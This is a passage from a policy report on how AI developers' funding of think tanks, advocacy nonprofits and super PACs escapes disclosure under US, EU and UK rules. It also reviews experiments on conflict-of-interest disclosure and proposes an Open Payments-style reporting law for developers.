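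Only the corporate foundation has to reveal the developer's name, and a company can avoid that by paying the think tank directly. The table shows what the law requires, but developers and think tanks can choose to disclose more. Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, although no law required it to.

### What the IRS stopped collecting in 2020

Advocacy groups and trade associations once had to give the IRS the names of their large donors, although the public could not see them. The agency dropped that requirement in 2018. Montana and New Jersey sued, and a federal judge threw out the change the following year because the agency had not asked for public comment first.

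The IRS then started again with a formal proposal in September 2019 and a hearing in February 2020, as Arnold & Porter's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Donor Reporting Requirements for Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2020) recounts. The final rule came out that May. According to Inside Political Law (2020), a legal blog, 501(c)(4) groups and trade associations now report only the amount each large donor gave. These organisations must keep the donors' names in their own records and produce the names if the IRS examines the organisation.

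The IRS (2020) said the change would have "no effect on transparency" because the public could see the same information as before. The public does see the same information, but the IRS can no longer tell from the forms when one donor funds several groups. If a developer gave $1 million to each of five advocacy groups, the IRS would receive five forms showing the amount but no name, and would have to examine the groups to find the connection.

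In April 2026 the Treasury announced that it would revise Form 990 to show more about grants and about charities that house other groups' projects, as Bloomberg Government's *IRS to Revise Tax-Exempt Form Amid Nonprofit Crackdown* (2026) reported. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the Treasury must first publish proposed rules and take comments. The present form remains in use until then.

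### Lobbying reports

If the developer spent the $1 million on a lobbying firm instead, the public would learn of it much sooner. Federal lobbyists report within 20 days of the end of each quarter, so a report covering March is due by April 20, about seven weeks after the payment. It lists the client, the lobbyists, the issues and an approximate amount.

Research grants don't appear in these reports. A lobbying group must identify an organisation that backs its work only if that organisation contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. Even then, the group can usually leave the name out of its filing if its website lists the organisation as a member or contributor.

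Trade associations make it harder to see who funds AI lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any other organisation. Its filings show what it lobbied on, but not which members' dues paid for the lobbying.

Searches of these filings also miss work that lobbyists describe in other terms. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of lobbying on data centres that a filing calls "energy infrastructure". Other work doesn't appear in lobbying data at all. A consulting firm run by Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, represents the Data Center Coalition in the rule-making discussions of PJM, which runs the power market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Those discussions may matter a great deal to AI developers.

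### Foreign agents and witnesses before Congress

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires much more disclosure. Someone who tries to influence American policy or public opinion at the request or direction of a foreign government, company or other foreign principal must register with the Justice Department within ten days. Agents must report their income and activities every six months and label the material they distribute so that readers know whom they represent.

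An American developer is not a foreign principal, so the act does not cover its grants. A think tank that wrote a paper at the direction of Mistral, a French developer, might have to register and label the paper, but it would have no such duty if OpenAI paid for the same paper on the same terms. Even when working for Mistral, the think tank might not have to register under the act, which exempts genuine academic work and lets many agents of foreign companies register as ordinary lobbyists instead.

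The House of Representatives requires witnesses who don't work for the government to disclose any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. The rule covers money that went to the witness, or to the organisation the witness represents, in the previous 36 months. Committees publish the disclosure forms a day before the hearing where they can, and no later than a day after it.

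The required disclosures don't include company money. A think tank's expert on AI liability would have to disclose a $10,000 federal grant on the subject, but not $1 million from a developer.

The House rule is stricter about the positions witnesses hold. Since 2021, it has also required them to disclose whether they are directors, officers or advisers of any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject. If any of the five researchers who left their company roles out of the 2024 article on AI policy held such a position, they would have had to disclose it when testifying at a House hearing on the same subject. The Senate has no equivalent rule for all its committees.

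### Super PACs that must name their donors

Election law requires far more disclosure than tax law. A super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, and it must report at least quarterly in an election year. For example, Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First in May 2026. Its next report was due in mid-July, about ten weeks later, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* covered the gift. If he had given the same sum to a think tank, the law would not have required anyone to tell the public.

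Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor may be another organisation. If a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives $1 million to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit, and the nonprofit can usually keep its own donors' names private. It is illegal to give to a super PAC in somebody else's name, but a donor who gives to the nonprofit and lets it decide how to spend the money normally stays anonymous.

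The two main networks in AI politics use nonprofits differently. Leading the Future's super PACs had raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from an online election-spending tracker. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $75 million of that, or 93%, under their own names.

Public First's three super PACs had raised $12.9 million as of October 2026, according to Citation Needed's tracker, *Public First*. Two-thirds of that, $8.55 million, came from Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit in the same network. Another $3.15 million came from six named people at Anthropic, including Amodei.

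| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Part that came from a nonprofit with undisclosed donors | None as of April 2026, according to Transformer | $8.55 million |
| Affiliated nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Reported size of the nonprofit | About $50 million in hand in August 2026 | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 |
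| Nonprofit's known donors | Leading the Future, $500,000 by the end of 2025 | Anthropic, $40 million by July 2026 |

The Public First figures are incomplete. The tracker records $23.3 million of spending by the three super PACs, $10.4 million more than it shows them raising. The PACs may have received money that the tracker had not yet recorded, or owed money to suppliers. Either way, the share that came through the nonprofit could have changed.

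Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* highlighted the arrangement in April, when the transfers stood at $5.5 million. It noted the irony that Public First Action, which lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, was hiding the source of its election money. The nonprofit declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the network under his own name, said that the use of a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but that doesn't help a voter who wants to know who paid for an advertisement.

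Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which supports work on AI risks, so its criticism of a group that is also concerned about those risks is not self-serving.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action a second $20 million in July and stated that neither gift could pay for efforts to elect or defeat candidates at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026). Under those terms, the election money whose source is hidden should not include Anthropic's.

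If Public First Action has kept to those terms, other donors paid for the $8.55 million. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only $20 million by then. That leaves about $60 million from others. The tracker names donors for only about $4.3 million of the super PACs' money, and those donors gave to the super PACs directly.

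A restricted gift can also help a group's election work indirectly. Campaigning for candidates cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity, so it must usually make up less than half of the group's spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million of other people's money on candidates and stay within the limit. Without Anthropic's gift, those other donors would have had to pay for the education as well.

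Public First Action would not break Anthropic's terms by dividing its spending this way, but no public record shows that it has done so. The group's 2026 tax return will give some idea of the split, but may not appear until November 2027, a year after the election.

Education can also be hard to distinguish from campaigning. Transformer describes a Public First Action advertisement that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. The advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity for tax purposes.

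Nonprofits that run issue advertisements without phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat" often have to report only their total income to the IRS each year, according to the news outlet NOTUS. A nonprofit must file a separate report for broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election, but it generally has to name only the donors who gave money for those advertisements.

### What Leading the Future leaves out

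Leading the Future is more open about its super PACs, but its nonprofit, Build American AI, is as closed as Public First Action. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in hand, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The known gift equals about 1% of that. The rest could have come from any AI developer or from people with no connection to the industry.

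Build American AI also announced its own super PAC, Building the Future, which began running advertisements in mid-October. If the nonprofit paid for it, Leading the Future's network ended the campaign with a super PAC funded by a nonprofit, as Public First had from the start. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that another group, Innovation Council Action, plans to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI policies. The group is a 501(c)(4) backed by the White House adviser David Sacks.

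A list of donors can't show how far a gift served a donor's company. Brockman is OpenAI's president, but he said he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has stated that no outside political group speaks for it. Announced totals can also be unreliable. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that the Brockmans never paid a second $25 million that Leading the Future had said they would give. In the spring, the network claimed to have raised $125 million when its filings showed $50 million.

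A super PAC whose donors are public can also hide who it ultimately pays. According to Birnbaum (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, filed a complaint with the election regulator alleging that two of Leading the Future's super PACs had sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. If that is true, the public can't tell who ultimately received that money.

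Campaign Legal Center estimates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterm elections. It describes this money as part of an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates, a description that does not fit Anthropic's gifts. The total can include only disclosed gifts, so the true figure may be higher.

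### The NAACP's members and California's charities

American law protects donors' names, and a case that began in 1956 illustrates why. Alabama tried to expel from the state a civil rights organisation, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and a court there ordered the NAACP to hand over its membership lists. The NAACP gave the state its other records but refused to name its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000.

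In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the NAACP did not have to give the state a list of its ordinary members. The Court reasoned that people have a right to join with others to promote a cause. A state can damage that right without banning anything, because people may leave a group, or never join, if they expect to suffer for it. The NAACP had shown that members whose names came out had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama said it needed the list to decide whether the association was doing business in the state illegally, but the names of ordinary members had little to do with that question.

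The court extended this protection in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). California required charities that raised money in the state to send its attorney general their full Schedule B, including donors' names. The state said it needed the forms to detect fraud and promised to keep them confidential. The foundation, which has ties to the Koch family, objected that its donors would face harassment, as did a conservative Christian law firm about its own donors.

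California lost by six votes to three. The majority applied a test called exacting scrutiny, under which a state must have an important reason for demanding donors' names, and the demand must be substantially related to that reason and narrowly tailored to it. California collected forms from tens of thousands of charities each year, but the trial court had found no case in which having them in advance had helped an investigation. The state had also put almost 2,000 of the confidential forms online by mistake.

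The majority struck down the rule for every charity, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. The three dissenting justices would have exempted only the groups that could show a real risk of reprisals.

### What the court left open for companies

Neither case forbids disclosure in general. In 1954 the court upheld a requirement that lobbyists report their income and spending, and it has repeatedly upheld rules that make political groups name the people who pay for their election work. In Citizens United, the 2010 decision that allowed companies to spend without limit on elections, eight of the nine justices also approved disclosure requirements. For both lobbying and elections, the government could give a specific reason why voters or legislators needed the information.

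A law that made large AI developers list their own grants to policy organisations would apply to a handful of companies, whereas California's applied to tens of thousands of charities. It would not expose ordinary members or small donors. Fear of exposure is also less likely to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from supporting a cause than a schoolteacher in Alabama in 1956.

Those differences might not be enough. Companies have free speech rights, so a court would probably still apply exacting scrutiny or something close to it. Such a law would also publish the names, whereas California had promised to keep them secret. It would expose the recipients as well as the companies, and a small group with unpopular views might lose a grant because the developer didn't want its customers to know about it.

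The government would therefore need evidence that hidden grants mislead legislators, and a threshold high enough to leave small gifts out. It might more easily defend rules that apply only to people who seek something from it, such as witnesses who want to testify. The Supreme Court has not decided a case about company grants to think tanks, so any forecast is uncertain.

The rules for pass-through funders are also unsettled. Leslie Lenkowsky, a scholar of philanthropy, expects opponents to use arguments "very similar to the Bonta case" against the Treasury's plans for charities that house other groups' projects. In Straight Arrow News' *Nonprofit donor anonymity overhaul faces free speech skepticism*, he predicts less resistance to a private report to the IRS than to a public one.

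### The European Union's register

The EU encourages think tanks to disclose through its Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. Registration is voluntary, but since 2021 an organisation has generally had to register before it can meet a European commissioner, speak at a public hearing in the European Parliament or get a long-term pass to its buildings.

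An organisation's reporting duties depend on whether it represents commercial interests. Companies and their trade associations report an estimate of how much they spend on influencing the EU. Think tanks and others that don't represent commercial interests report their total budget and main types of funding. They must also name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget.

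The developer's $1 million would trigger that rule only at a think tank with a budget under $10 million. A think tank with a budget of $20 million would not have to name the developer, because the gift would be 5% of its budget. The rule is still stronger than American law, which would not require either think tank to name the developer publicly.

The register has other familiar gaps. An organisation names only its direct funders, so a developer that gave through a foundation or an association would not appear. Organisations update their entries once a year. The register's staff can remove an organisation that gives false information but cannot fine it. A think tank that publishes papers about EU law but never asks for a meeting has little reason to register.

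### Practice in Britain

Britain requires less disclosure. A think tank that is a registered charity in England or Wales must send its accounts to the Charity Commission, the regulator, within ten months of the end of its financial year. The accounts are public and show the total received in donations, but they don't have to name the donors. A think tank that is an ordinary company files accounts with the company registry, and those don't have to name donors either. In both cases, the $1 million would appear only as part of a total.

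Britain's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. It leaves out companies' own lobbyists and think tanks that speak for themselves. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, so a reader can find out that a minister met a think tank, but the lists don't show who funds it.

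Britain opened a newer register of foreign influence in July 2025. People who try to influence British politics at the direction of a foreign government must register, usually within 28 days. As with most of the money that reaches American think tanks, a private developer's grant falls outside the register, even if a Californian developer is funding a London think tank.

Openness in Britain therefore depends mainly on think tanks' own choices and on pressure from Who Funds You? and similar groups. Some think tanks name every large donor with the amount, while others name none, and both practices comply with the law.

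## What disclosure does to readers, advisers and funders

A law that made every think tank name its funders would inform readers, but they would still have to decide how to use that information. The law might also change how authors write and how companies donate. Researchers have tested some of these effects in experiments, mostly with doctors, economists or students, so the results apply only roughly to policy work.

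### What readers do with a declared interest

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed academic economists and 1,500 American adults. Respondents said how far they believed a paper's finding, then learned something about the author's interests or data and said how this changed their trust. An author's conflict of interest lowered trust by 28% on average. For economics papers, trust fell by 34% among the public and by 25% among the most prominent economists.

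| What people learned about the paper | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| An interested company paid the author $10,000 in consulting fees | −37% |
| An interested company paid the author $1 million in consulting fees | −44% |
| A company supplied the data and gave up its right to review the paper | +12% |
| A company supplied the data and could review the paper before release | −52% |

Making the fee 100 times larger lowered trust by only 7 more percentage points, while giving the company the right to review the paper lowered it by 64 points. People seem to worry more about a company's control over a paper than about how much it pays.

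Economists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. Specialists in industrial organisation, the study of markets and competition, trusted a paper on financial trading 36% less when its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, while financial economists trusted it only 15% less. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, the industrial organisation specialists lost less trust than the financial economists did. Barrios and colleagues conclude that experts underestimate bias among close colleagues, although experts may be better at judging whether the work is sound.

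The 28% figure may understate how much less people value a conflicted paper, because someone who expects conflicts to be common will already have lowered their trust. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

discount = r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

Here r is the fall in trust, and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict. In one leading economics journal, 39% of papers had a potential conflict, which gives a λ of 0.39. If r is 0.28, the discount is also 39%, so a conflicted paper is worth 61% as much to a reader as the same paper without the conflict.

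ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and regulation, questioned the assumptions behind this measure, including how common conflicts are. The result depends heavily on that last assumption. The discount would be 30% if readers expected conflicts in 10% of papers, and 66% if they expected them in 80%.

The survey also measured self-reports rather than behaviour. Participants knew the survey was about conflicts of interest. The researchers had to convert participants' answers into percentages, counting "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20%, for example.

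A trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tested directly whether disclosure changes reviewers' behaviour, and found no effect (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*). The journal's reviewers do not normally see authors' declarations of interest. For papers submitted between 2014 and 2018, software sent the declarations to about half of the reviewers, so a paper usually had some reviewers who saw them and some who did not.

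Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5. For the 319 papers in the main analysis whose authors declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the declaration gave an average score of 2.96 and the others gave 2.85. The difference was small enough to be chance, and supporters of disclosure would expect the declaration to lower scores. The journal's editors had earlier said that a difference of about 0.4 would change their decision on a paper, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference of that size.

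In a later survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received a declaration remembered it, so they had not simply missed the information. Reviewers also said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But nobody had told them how, and John and colleagues point out that no agreed method exists.

The reviewers could also examine a paper's methods, so learning who funded it may have added little to what they knew. Many of the declared conflicts were mild. Only 115 of the 525 papers with a conflict reported commercial funding, and most of the rest reported money from governments, nonprofits and universities or had vague disclosures. The result for commercially funded papers was similar but less precise. A congressional aide who can't check a think tank's model has more reason than the reviewers did to consider who funded it, but no better guidance on how much to discount its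 conclusion.

Disclosure sometimes affects real decisions. Barrios and colleagues cite a study of a database of important new research selected for family doctors. It found that disclosing an author's conflict made a paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to be included.

### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure may also change the advice itself. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which disclosure made advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes the procedure in detail.

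The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University, divided into estimators and advisers. Estimators had to guess the value of the coins in six jars, and saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Before each guess, the estimator received a written suggestion from an anonymous adviser.

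Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error and nothing if they were more than $5 out. The experimenters divided the advisers into three groups:

- Aligned: advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, on the same scale as the estimator.
- Hidden conflict: advisers earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Estimators did not know this.
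- Disclosed conflict: advisers had the same incentive to push guesses up, and a note in large bold type under the suggestion informed the estimator.

A guess that earned a conflicted adviser the most therefore earned the estimator nothing. Advisers also privately wrote down their own best estimate and could earn up to $2 for accuracy, so the experimenters could compare what advisers believed with what they suggested. Everyone received $7.50 plus their earnings from one randomly chosen jar.

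| Average per jar | Aligned | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

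Disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but they discounted the suggestion by only about $2.50 more. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

The increases in bias and error were statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold. Participants also tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion could bring a guess closer to the truth. The average guess in the disclosed group, $18.14, was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

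A second experiment avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers whose incentives were aligned suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose the conflict suggested $255,000. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

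### Why the advice got worse and listeners corrected too little

Advisers who expect a listener to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Loewenstein and colleagues found mixed evidence for the first explanation. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back because they thought listeners would reject an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for the second explanation was stronger, since participants considered biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

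People have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. Some students first saw a suggestion of 422 million, and others saw 141 million. Some were also warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

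Even an estimator who can resist anchoring has to work out how much to correct for a conflict. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers with a hidden conflict suggested, on average, $3.32 more than their own private estimate, while those who disclosed the conflict suggested $7.10 more. An estimator who subtracted exactly the usual distortion from a hidden conflict would still have ended up too high, because disclosure had increased the distortion.

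A disclosure made in person can also put pressure on the listener. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one clearly better than the other. Some advisers got a prize only if the person chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. People who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable about appearing to accuse the adviser or refusing to help. The pressure was much weaker when people learned of the conflict privately from someone else. A legislator's aide might likewise find it easier to act on a public database than on a disclosure an expert makes in person.

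### When advisers can refuse the money

In the coin-jar experiment, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether this mattered. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and recipients had to estimate the number after seeing only a small corner of the grid. When advisers had no choice about their pay, disclosure again made their advice more biased. On average, they advised 29 dots too many without disclosure and 92 too many with it.

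Sah and Loewenstein then let a new group of advisers choose between pay for an accurate answer and a larger payment for an answer that was much too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the larger payment, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose the conflict, 33% chose it, and most of those who refused gave ethical reasons. The share of recipients who got within ten dots of the correct answer rose from 14% to 35%.

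A third experiment added voluntary disclosure. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was mandatory. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as mandatory disclosure, but the experimenters told recipients when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which readers of a think tank's paper are not told.

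A second opinion can also help. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave conflicted advice less weight if they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But this seemed to work only when both sources were labelled, the two pieces of advice arrived together and the bias was clear. Other experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm from disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that many of the favourable results would carry over to real life, because the experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

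Most think tanks can refuse a grant, so the experiments in which advisers had a choice are the better guide to how think tanks would respond to disclosure. A think tank that had to print a developer's name on its paper might turn down the money. An organisation that gets nearly all its income from one philanthropy, or relies on developers for access to their models, is less free to refuse, so its position is closer to that of the coin-jar advisers. Unlike those advisers, its authors publish under their own names, and other experts can point out their exaggerations for years afterwards.

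### What ExxonMobil did after exposure

Disclosure can also change whom a company funds. In September 2006 Bob Ward of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to ExxonMobil's British subsidiary about its grants to groups that misrepresented climate science. He said the company's representatives had promised at a meeting that July to stop the funding, and he asked when it would do so. The Union of Concerned Scientists published its list of 43 groups four months after his letter.

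In its corporate citizenship report for 2007, ExxonMobil promised to end grants to "several public policy research groups" because their views on climate might distract people from discussing future energy supplies. According to a critical 2018 article in Common Dreams, the company did drop the Cato Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Heartland Institute and the Institute for Energy Research. But it had promised to drop only "several" groups, and it continued to fund others that disputed climate science or opposed climate policy.

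By the article's count, ExxonMobil gave such groups nearly $23 million from 1998 to 2007 and $13.2 million from 2008 to 2017, a fall of about 43%. The second figure includes money for the US Chamber of Commerce, which the company had promised $1 million a year from 2014. If the total includes all four payments up to 2017, the other groups received about $9.2 million, or 60% less than in the previous decade.

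Exposure probably contributed to this fall, since the promise came within about two years of the letter and the study. But Democrats had taken control of Congress in January 2007, and a company expecting climate laws might have wanted to distance itself from the groups anyway. Dropping a few grantees did not end the debate they had helped to create. Among the 20 conservative think tanks that Coan and colleagues studied, the share of claims that attacked climate campaigners and scientists as unreliable peaked in late 2009 and early 2010, after a leak of climate researchers' emails.

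ExxonMobil's later gifts are also hard to explain simply as a way to control the groups it funded. It gave the American Enterprise Institute $160,000 in 2017, although an economist there had attacked the company for supporting a carbon tax and the Paris climate agreement. In July 2018, ExxonMobil left the American Legislative Exchange Council after a disagreement over climate policy. The Common Dreams article treats the company's stated support for climate policy as public relations. The company may also have valued these groups for their work on other subjects, such as taxes and regulation.

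### Brulle's study and the rise of Donors Trust

A company that stops making public grants may have stopped giving or found another way to give. Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Drexel University, published the best-known evidence on this question in 2014. He identified nearly $560 million that 140 foundations gave to 91 conservative organisations from 2003 to 2010, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. Some of these organisations worked on climate only part of the time, so the total does not measure spending against climate policy.

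Brulle found that traceable gifts from the ExxonMobil and Koch foundations dwindled after 2007. Over the whole period he studied, the share of funding that came through Donors Trust rose from about 3% to nearly a quarter. Donors Trust runs donor-advised funds for conservative and libertarian donors and does not publish their names.

Grant records show where Donors Trust sent money but not whose account it came from, so they cannot confirm what many people concluded, that the companies had moved their money there to hide it. The timing fits that conclusion, but the same increase could have come from new donors, or from existing donors who wanted privacy as the dispute over climate laws grew.

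Rerouted ExxonMobil money is unlikely to explain the increase, because the amounts are too small. The 140 foundations gave about $70 million a year on average, so a rise from 3% to nearly a quarter of that total would be about $15 million a year. ExxonMobil's known support for such groups fell by only about $1 million a year after 2007. Even if the company had secretly rerouted all of that money, it would explain less than a tenth of the increase.

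ExxonMobil's withdrawal may also look larger than it was because Brulle studied foundations, while the corporation gave directly to policy groups too. Its own lists show that it kept doing so after 2007. To prove that any donor had rerouted money, a researcher would need the account records of Donors Trust or letters like those between ExxonMobil and Atlas.

Laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors offer better evidence of how funders react to disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises several studies of such laws in the United States. A federal law had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. If AI developers responded in the same way, fewer think tanks would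 take their money, but those that did might depend on it more.

### Where disclosure needs limits on funders' control

Disclosure alone will probably discourage some organisations from taking money that would embarrass them. It can also give reporters and auditors the records they need to put pressure on a funder, as they did with ExxonMobil. It is much less reliable for helping someone judge a particular paper, and it may encourage an author who can't refuse the money to exaggerate.

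Voluntary disclosure also puts organisations that disclose at a disadvantage. Suppose two think tanks accept the same grant from an AI developer and only one discloses it. If readers react as they did in the survey, that think tank loses about a quarter of readers' trust, while the other loses none unless somebody finds out. This may be one reason why *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) found a conflict-of-interest statement in only three of more than 10,000 papers.

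A funder that has been named can still review a paper, delay it or block it. Only the grant agreement can prevent this, by giving the funder no right to see the work before publication or to change it. The survey suggests that an organisation would benefit from publishing such a term. When a company had given up its right to review a paper, economists' trust rose by about 20%, although the public's hardly changed. Barrios and colleagues point out that standard declarations rarely give this kind of detail. It mattered for FrontierMath, because just naming OpenAI would not have revealed that the company had most of the answers.

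A funder with no right to review a paper can still refuse to renew the grant. Longer grants weaken this threat, as does a cap on the share of an organisation's budget that comes from one source. Neither would prevent industrial selection, because the developer would still choose whom to fund. To remove that influence, the developer would have to let others choose, for example by paying into a fund whose grants an independent panel awards. Some developers might give less on those terms, and policy organisations would then have to find the money elsewhere or do less work.

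## Rules that would reveal hidden developer funding

A law on hidden funding has to specify who must report, what counts as a payment, how soon reports are due and who checks them. US rules on drug companies' payments to doctors already cover these points, and much of their wording would also suit AI developers' payments to policy organisations.

### How drug companies report payments to doctors

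Makers of drugs and medical devices must tell the federal government what they give to doctors, certain other clinicians and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) publishes the records in a searchable database, Open Payments. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) counts 1,798 companies that reported for 2024. Their payments, together with doctors' ownership stakes in the companies, came to $13.18 billion. The database holds 17.07 million records for 2025, according to PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026).

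Companies collect the data for a calendar year and file it by March 31 of the next. Recipients then have 45 days to check the entries about them and dispute any errors, and companies have another 15 days to make corrections. CMS publishes the results by June 30, although a company can ask it to hold back records of research on new products. *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (CMS, 2026) states that an entry is not meant to suggest an improper relationship.

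The law does not cover payments to think tanks or patient groups, so the database would not show a drug company's $1 million gift to a think tank.

### An annual list from developers

A similar law for AI would make each large developer publish a yearly list of the policy organisations it had paid, with the amount, date, purpose and form of every payment. ExxonMobil published most of this voluntarily. The law could use the definition of a large developer in SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, which is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That definition would leave out venture capital firms that invest in developers, so the law would have to add large investors to include Andreessen and Horowitz's firm.

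The law should define a policy organisation by what it does, because tax status is a poor guide. It could cover any body outside government that has published policy recommendations, testified to a legislature or commented on a proposed rule in the past two years. Bertrand and colleagues found that charities often comment on proposed rules in the year after a company's gift, so the developer should also have to add to its list any recipient that starts such work within a year of being paid.

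The list's usefulness depends on the reporting threshold. Drug companies must report any payment worth $13.82 or more in 2026, and smaller ones if the year's total for one recipient exceeds $138.13, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. Limits that low make sense for doctors' meals, but would fill a list of policy grants with trivial entries. ExxonMobil's cut-off of $5,000 left out less than 1% of its policy giving in 2002. The law should apply the cut-off to a recipient's total for the year, or a developer could avoid disclosure by splitting a grant into payments of $4,999.

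*§ 403.902 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a payment in medicine as "a transfer of anything of value". If the law copied that definition for AI developers, free computing and borrowed staff would count. A developer could value free use of a public model at the price customers pay, and list access to an unreleased model without an amount.

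The law also needs to define control, since a developer can give through bodies it does not own. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that OpenAI's foundation shares all but one board member with the company. In December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). A law that covered only a developer's subsidiaries would miss this foundation, because a nonprofit has no shareholders.

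Medicine's rules treat two companies as linked if the same people or firms own at least 5% of both. That test alone would be too broad for AI, because an investment fund that owned 5% of both Google and Microsoft would link two rivals. A better law would cover any body that shares at least half its directors with the developer, or that got most of its assets from the developer. The second condition would cover Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund.

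Medicine's disclosure timetable is too slow for policy debates. A payment made on March 2, 2026 would appear by June 30, 2027, almost 16 months later and no sooner than in a tax return. Developers could instead file quarterly, as lobbyists do, and the public would learn of the payment by April 20, 2026. The database could mark each entry as unchecked until the recipient has had 45 days to dispute it.

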